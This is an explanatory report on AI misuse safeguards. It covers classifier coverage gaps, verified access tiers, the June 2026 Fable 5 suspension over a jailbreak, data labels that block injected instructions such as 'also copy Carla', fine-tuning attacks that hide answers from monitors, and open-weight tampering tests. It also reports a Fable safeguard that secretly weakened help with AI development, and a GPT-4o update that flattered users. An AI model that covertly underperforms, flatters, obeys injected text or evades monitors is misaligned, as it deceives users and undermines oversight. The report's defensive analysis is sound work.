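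Smaller faults of this kind had appeared before. In the bounty programme for the first version, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier with stronger attacks would not have prevented either failure. Two simple checks might have caught the contractor gap much sooner. The company could compare the number of exchanges its models serve on each route with the number its classifiers score, using a count that classifier settings cannot switch off. It could also regularly send a harmless test message through every route, including those for staff and contractors, which the classifiers should always block, and raise an alarm whenever the model answers.

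## Restricting users, tools and fine-tuning services

A classifier has access only to the conversation, which often isn't enough to determine whether a request is dangerous. A request for a working exploit might come from a bank's security team or from someone planning to steal from the bank. Companies therefore also restrict who may use a capability, what an AI agent may do with it, and what customers may train a model to do.

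### Checking who the user is

Anthropic's support page *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security professionals. Each tier gives approved users Claude Mythos and recent Opus and Sonnet models, with looser cybersecurity safeguards than the public gets.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
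| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to supply its registration number and describe its security work. For Red Team Access, it also needs evidence of competence. A testing firm could show a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

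Other requirements guard against theft of an approved account, since a thief would also get the looser safeguards. Organisations in the two higher tiers must declare that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and limit outbound network connections. Anthropic also keeps users' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

Approved users still face many controls. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, and the biology safeguards don't change. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model on clients' behalf, and it can't let those clients prompt the model themselves.

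OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals on general-purpose models for defensive work, while its Red tier adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards for anyone without Red access. Individuals must protect their accounts with a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they also go through a government ID check. After correcting a fault in its verification system, OpenAI withdrew access from the affected Blue users and asked them to apply again.

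### Who is shut out

OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic may refuse organisations that it can't identify or whose governments could compel them to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

None of these reasons implies that the applicant means harm. A gifted independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, while a malicious employee of an approved firm might. Identity checks are much better at establishing who someone is than at predicting what they will do, so companies still need to monitor approved users.

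OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations whose proposed research fits their institutional mission. Each organisation must put someone in charge of handling insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Anthropic had no such route when it launched Fable 5, so it blocked almost all biology queries for everyone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this by noting that good and bad uses can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even after the company loosened the safeguards in August, professional biologists couldn't use Fable for their research. Anthropic has since enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it is setting up with the US government.

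Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* objects to a company holding this much power over who may use what, especially when restrictions made for safety also suit its business. In its best example, which doesn't involve weapons, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, without telling them. After criticism, Anthropic switched to openly handing those requests to Opus 4.8. Visible restrictions are better for users, who can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about.

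### Giving each user a different model

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so only the safeguards keep Fable users from the capabilities that Mythos users get. GRAM, which trains knowledge of dangerous subjects into removable modules, could restrict access more firmly. A company could load the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and the cybersecurity module for a security-testing firm, and give the public a model with neither. A member of the public who jailbroke that model would gain far fewer dangerous capabilities.

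The company would still have to decide who gets which module, and anyone who stole a laboratory's account could use the virology module. Because the core also learns some of each subject, the company would probably want classifiers on the public version as well.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government restricted users by nationality in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

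The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specifics, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

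Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak got past a safeguard without giving an attacker any new capability. But this account comes from a company that badly wanted its product back. Stratechery reported during the dispute that White House officials suggested Anthropic's leaders had been too casual about legitimate security concerns.

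On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

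Restricting users by nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, because the jailbreak works just as well for Americans. But the episode exposed a weakness in offering a powerful model to unidentified users. When the government restricted who could use Fable, the company could only switch it off for everyone. Mythos had a short list of known customers, so the government could clear some of them first.

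Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it unlock?
- How much human effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first question, based on Anthropic's evidence. A shared scale might help a government choose a milder response than a recall, but only if someone other than the developer can check the scores.

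### Acting on accounts

A company can also act against the user behind a series of requests by demanding more information, narrowing their access or closing their account. To do this fairly, it needs a record of what the user has asked over time. Anthropic therefore began keeping all Fable conversations for 30 days, including those of business customers it had promised zero retention. Anthropic said it would not train on this data, but Stratechery suspects it eventually will.

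In September 2026 Anthropic published its third report on misuse since March 2025, covering cases found between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved research that could have led to biological weapons, including the grant application on the chikungunya virus mentioned earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company considered its 2025 models too weak to help a skilled user with dangerous biology. It therefore aimed those models' safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It can no longer rule out that its current models could help skilled users, so it restricts a much wider range of biology on them.

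In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Closing an account is a heavier penalty and needs better evidence. If the applicant was an honest vaccine researcher, the block denied them some help with writing, but a ban could have ended their whole laboratory's access. Reviewing earlier conversations or checking the institution behind the application would make the decision to close an account safer.

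The report is weak evidence of how well enforcement works. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had caught, so readers can't tell from them how many it missed. Only one case, a large covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. A person whose account is closed may also switch to an open-weight model or return under another name, though identity checks make returning harder.

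### Restricting attacks on encryption

A list of prohibited capabilities can't include one that nobody expected. In late 2026, AI companies told the US government that they had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Reports followed that the National Security Agency had pressed the companies to curb such research. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic banned all customers from using Claude to find ways of breaking encryption.

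This is stricter than the company's approach to software flaws, where it gives vetted defenders more access than the public. One possible justification is that defenders can often repair a software flaw within days, while replacing a weak encryption method across millions of devices can take years. During that time, every extra person who can find the weakness adds to the danger.

Anthropic's rule hinders cryptographers, who learn whether a system is secure by trying to break it. It also needs a classifier that can distinguish an attack on encryption from a student's exercise or a programmer's attempt to fix an encryption library. Its great advantage is that a company can change the software around a model far faster than it can retrain the model. But the protection is temporary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed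 models in 2027, and the rule won't apply to them.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent chooses its own actions as it works, so its developer can't list them all in advance. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes limiting the effects an agent may have during a task, such as which data it discloses, to whom, and how much money it spends. Tool permissions are too coarse for this, because permission to send email doesn't limit what the agent sends or who receives it.

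Labels on data make such limits enforceable. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise two files and email the summary to Ana. Each file has a label listing who may read it:

- Salary file: Ana and Ben.
- Project plan: Ana, Ben and Carla.
- Summary of both: Ana and Ben, the only people on both lists.

Each item *x* has a label *R*(*x*), the set of people who may read it, and anything made from *x* and *y* gets the label *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*). Before the email goes out, ordinary code outside the model checks that the recipient is in the summary's label and that the manager authorised sending them the summary.

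Suppose someone hides the words "also copy Carla" in the project plan. The model may obey, but the code stops the email because Carla isn't on the label. If the hidden words name Ben instead, the label allows the email, but the code still stops it because the manager never authorised sending it to him. In Wei and Xiong's terms, data can inform the agent's decisions but can't widen its authority. The protection doesn't depend on the model noticing the trick, so it can be a firm guarantee, unlike a classifier's verdict.

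The guarantee holds only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the check, the labels are correct and stay attached, and each tool works as described. Wei and Xiong state each of their formal results with the assumption it needs. For instance, a spending limit fails if two sub-agents can use the same allowance at the same time, so the system has to reserve the money in one indivisible step.

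Real systems often fall well short of these conditions. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey which found that about 41 per cent of 7,973 online servers providing tools to agents required no authentication. They also compared 55 recent systems with their model and found that none covered every part of it. They have not yet measured how their design performs in use.

Labels work best against outsiders who try to hijack an honest user's agent, but they do less against a dishonest user, because the user grants the agent's authority. The company can set limits that the user can't change, such as letting a security-testing agent connect only to machines whose owners have agreed to the test. But that wouldn't stop the user from copying the agent's exploit code and running it elsewhere.

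Wei and Xiong claim that authorisation, rather than alignment, should control agents. This is persuasive for payments and file transfers, where the harm is the action itself. When the danger is knowledge, the agent may only need to reply to the user, which nearly every task permits. A rule about who may read a paragraph doesn't depend on whether the paragraph explains how to make a pathogen more lethal.

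### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Identity checks and tool permissions sit outside the weights, so a customer can't remove them by fine-tuning. The model's own refusals are easier to lose. A company that sells fine-tuning can protect them at several points:

1. It decides who may fine-tune which models, and can reserve the most capable ones for vetted customers.
2. It runs a classifier over the training examples and rejects harmful ones.
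3. It trains the model itself, so it can mix in refusals or limit how far the training changes the model's first words.
4. It tests the new model for dangerous knowledge and willingness to help, and compares the results with those from before the training.
5. It keeps its classifiers running on the finished model's traffic, and can withdraw the model if they find misuse.

The second step catches the crudest attacks, but training examples can do damage without looking harmful. In Cao and colleagues' study, ordinary instructions and code weakened refusals. A classifier would have found nothing to flag in that data, though testing the finished model would have revealed the change.

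A deliberate attacker can also hide from that test. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, studied defences that judge one training example or one answer at a time. They built training sets entirely from harmless text that the model might have written. The fine-tuned model then conveyed answers to harmful multiple-choice questions through small variations in otherwise harmless replies. The attack worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and evaded a stronger monitor that the researchers had designed. They extracted only multiple-choice answers, which contain far less information than a laboratory procedure, but their result means that classifiers can approve every example and every reply and still miss the attack.

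A provider can instead audit the whole fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave an AI agent the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning, and had it score the job's risk. They tested it on eight kinds of attack that basic screening of the data missed. With its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless jobs, the agent caught 56 per cent of the malicious ones, including some that hid their content in a cipher.

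Suppose a company runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. The auditor would flag about 6 of those and 100 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 19 would be correct. People could review 106 jobs before releasing the models, but they couldn't do the same for millions of chats. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the researchers measured it on only five harmless models, and real customers fine-tune for a far wider range of purposes.

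Screening fine-tuning data is easier if the developer has removed the dangerous knowledge from the model. A model that merely refuses still has the knowledge, so a customer may need only a few innocuous examples to restore its dangerous answers. But a customer who wants to teach a filtered model virology has to upload virology material, which a classifier is much more likely to recognise.

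## Choosing controls for a particular release

To choose among these controls, a developer first has to work out what it will still control after the release. Suppose a company has a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The company could host the model on its own servers, host it and let customers fine-tune it, or publish the weights.

### Three ways to release one model

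If the company only hosts the model, every layer stays in place, and the company can replace a weak classifier or close an account after launch. The main test is how much work it takes to get dangerous answers out of the complete system with prompts alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls separately to find weak ones, and together to find faults that appear only in combination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a release of this type in September 2026, with stronger safeguards because the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Even with hosting, people can use a safeguarded model's outputs to train an unsafeguarded one, and none of these tests measures that risk.

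Once customers can fine-tune the model, the company should expect their training to weaken refusals and unlearning, even when the customers mean no harm. It therefore has to send both harmless and malicious fine-tuning jobs through its own screening, then test the resulting copies as well as the original. If the copies do badly, the company can still release the model and hold back the fine-tuning service.

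Once a company releases a model's weights, it can rely only on safeguards built into the model to prevent misuse, and it can't withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

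| Release | Controls that still bind | What to test | Result that should delay release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | All three layers | Effort needed to jailbreak the full system; whether all traffic reaches the classifiers | A universal jailbreak within the assumed attacker's means, or a route that bypasses the classifiers |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Data filtering, classifiers, account checks and screening of jobs; refusals and unlearning only in part | Dangerous knowledge and compliance after harmless and malicious fine-tuning, with classifiers and probes running | Fine-tuned copies that give dangerous answers the classifiers miss (delay the fine-tuning service) |
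| Open weights | Data filtering, until someone trains the knowledge back in; other changes to the weights for as long as they survive tampering | The most dangerous version an attacker could make with a stated budget | A tampered version that crosses the danger threshold set beforehand |

The budget in the last row should be that of the most capable group likely to share its work, rather than that of an ordinary user. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and share the result with everyone else. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, wants developers to write down the attacker's money, time, skills and organisation before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer who dislikes a result can decide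 afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic.

The company can also choose an option between hosting the model and publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues sort releases into green (publish), yellow (restrict or release in stages) and red (suspend). Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the weights last. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) similarly proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports, based on both the model and society's readiness for it. Releasing in stages gives defenders time to prepare and can reveal unexpected uses. But the company would learn little from months of ordinary API traffic about what fine-tuning could bring out of the weights, so it still needs the tampering test.

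### When layers add up

Suppose refusal training and a classifier each stop 95 per cent of harmful attempts. The share that gets past both is

*P*(both fail) = *P*(refusal fails) × *P*(classifier fails, given that refusal failed)

If refusal training and the classifier each fail on 5 per cent of attempts, and the failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of attempts get past both. If the same attempts defeat both controls, the figure is 0.05 × 1, or 5 per cent, and the classifier adds nothing. Even if only half of the attempts that beat the refusal training also beat the classifier, 2.5 per cent get through, ten times as many as when the failures are independent.

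A developer can measure the second factor by running the classifier on attempts that have already beaten the refusal training, but not by testing each control on a separate set of attacks. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.25 per cent chance of success, has a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so closing the accounts of people who keep trying helps even when the other controls are good.

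Data filtering and circuit breaking should fail against different attempts to extract dangerous knowledge, because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model and circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues tested the two separately and together in *Deep Ignorance*. Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt included 16 other hazardous questions with their answers. Filtering did better, on average, against prompts that a program had optimised to draw out the knowledge. The combination resisted the 16-example prompts and direct changes to the model's activations better than filtering alone, but it was at most slightly better against fine-tuning.

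The combination also kept models from using a dangerous abstract pasted into the prompt, but it stopped working once the researchers fine-tuned the models. The fine-tuning probably disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied what the filter had left out. An estimate like 0.25 per cent doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who plans a separate method for each defence.

The combination is therefore more useful on a hosted model without fine-tuning access than on an open-weight model, because outsiders can supply the abstract to the hosted model but can't retrain its weights.

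### A safety case for a hosted model

A release decision needs an argument as well as test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Shah and colleagues distinguish an inability case, the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability, from a control case, the argument that safeguards stop people from using a dangerous capability the model has.

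Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for an imaginary company with a hosted assistant. The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold *T*. It rests on several smaller claims:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
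- The company's tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work.
- The company will correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards *T*.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

Here, a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The evidence comes from a red team paid to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests. For each member, the company plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. Banning the red-teamers' accounts would slow the test, so the company leaves them open and adds the delay each ban would have caused.

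An "uplift model" then turns that effort into risk. Let *Q* be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra days needed to get *r* of them past the safeguards. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days, then

*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

With the safeguards, novices take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up first. Suppose a novice making 5 requests a day has a 10 per cent chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days, and the safeguards add 40 days. Of ten novices who try each year, five would last 20 days but only two would last 60. Ignoring any chance of success at other times, the expected number of successes falls from 0.5 to 0.2 a year. If 0.1 would have happened without the assistant, the safeguards have cut the assistant's contribution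 from 0.4 to 0.1. Multiplying that contribution by the damage per success gives a figure to compare with *T*.

The red team keeps working after launch. It searches online for new jailbreaks and can buy any that a novice could afford. If the risk model predicts that risk will pass *T*, the company must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month, because the main claim would no longer hold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, and risk took three months to pass *T*, so responding within a month was fast enough.

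That result depends on illustrative parameters, and the paper describes its uplift model as a toy. The month's delay also suits a slow biological project much better than a cyberattack, for which it could be far too long. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the simulated company network took less than six hours. Other assumptions already look doubtful for 2026 models. Anthropic can no longer rule out that its models help skilled users, and its biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. A real company would need a separate argument for skilled attackers and continuous proof that its safeguards were running.

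When a model's weights are open, users can switch off its safeguards and the developer can't restrict access later. The developer therefore can't rely on these controls and needs to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability even after tampering.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made roughly that argument before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch.

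They used reinforcement learning, first rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to research questions with a web browser, using public and in-house biology questions and synthetic laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a practice system. They gave the model a command line and a browser, and blocked sites containing the solutions.

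They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below its High level of risk. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests.

The biology training improved the model's results considerably, partly by removing refusals. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's external tests, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often only slightly, and it fell short of human experts at finding faults in protocols.

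The cyber training produced almost no improvement. Every version of gpt-oss performed no better than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misusing tools or stopping too early.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI released the weights after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

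This test was far more demanding than the fine-tuning attacks in most academic studies, some of which would cost a few dollars, but it wasn't a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues used simple agent software and fairly small datasets. They also didn't train the model on the hazardous documents filtered out of its original corpus, and they accept that doing so might have made it more capable. They found that halving the amount of some biology data in pretraining had no clear effect. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering failed, but a model that sees half the biology documents can still learn most of what the full set contains.

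The test also measures only what attackers could do in 2025. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. Attackers have unlimited time with open weights, and their tools will keep improving while the released weights stay the same.

### Is a release acceptable if it adds little?

OpenAI's decision rested partly on marginal risk. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another deprives honest users and barely hinders the attackers. This is a good argument when the comparison is fair. Wallace and colleagues leaned towards caution in one respect by fine-tuning only their own model, which probably made it look more dangerous relative to rival open models than it was.

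Closed models are a more doubtful baseline. Wallace and colleagues used the non-refusing o3 to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks or by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests. That assumes the safeguards on closed models are easy to evade. Red-teamers found only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's latest classifiers, so an open model that only equals a well-guarded closed one could still add a lot of risk. Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and fine-tune. A small model that matches a huge one makes the capability available to people who couldn't run the huge one.

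The marginal-risk argument gets weaker with repetition. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, the best open model scores 40, and developers consider a gain of 3 points negligible. After seven releases, each 3 points better than the last, the best open model scores 61 and is dangerous, even though every release passed the marginal test. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend. Moonshot's aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro, to avoid advancing the overall frontier, has the same flaw.

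Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing a release needs on how the model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well below them. That was reasonable when the best closed models were below the danger threshold. Now that OpenAI has rated a model Critical for cybersecurity, an open model could be well behind it and still be dangerous.

A fixed limit on absolute capability, set before testing, would prevent this drift. Below the limit, a small marginal risk is a sensible reason to publish. The decision is harder when another developer has already released weights for a model above the limit. Refusing to publish a similar model would protect few people, but a developer that wants to publish should have to show that the existing model is as capable after the same fine-tuning and as easy to use. If it can't show both, it should host the model instead, since it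 can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published.
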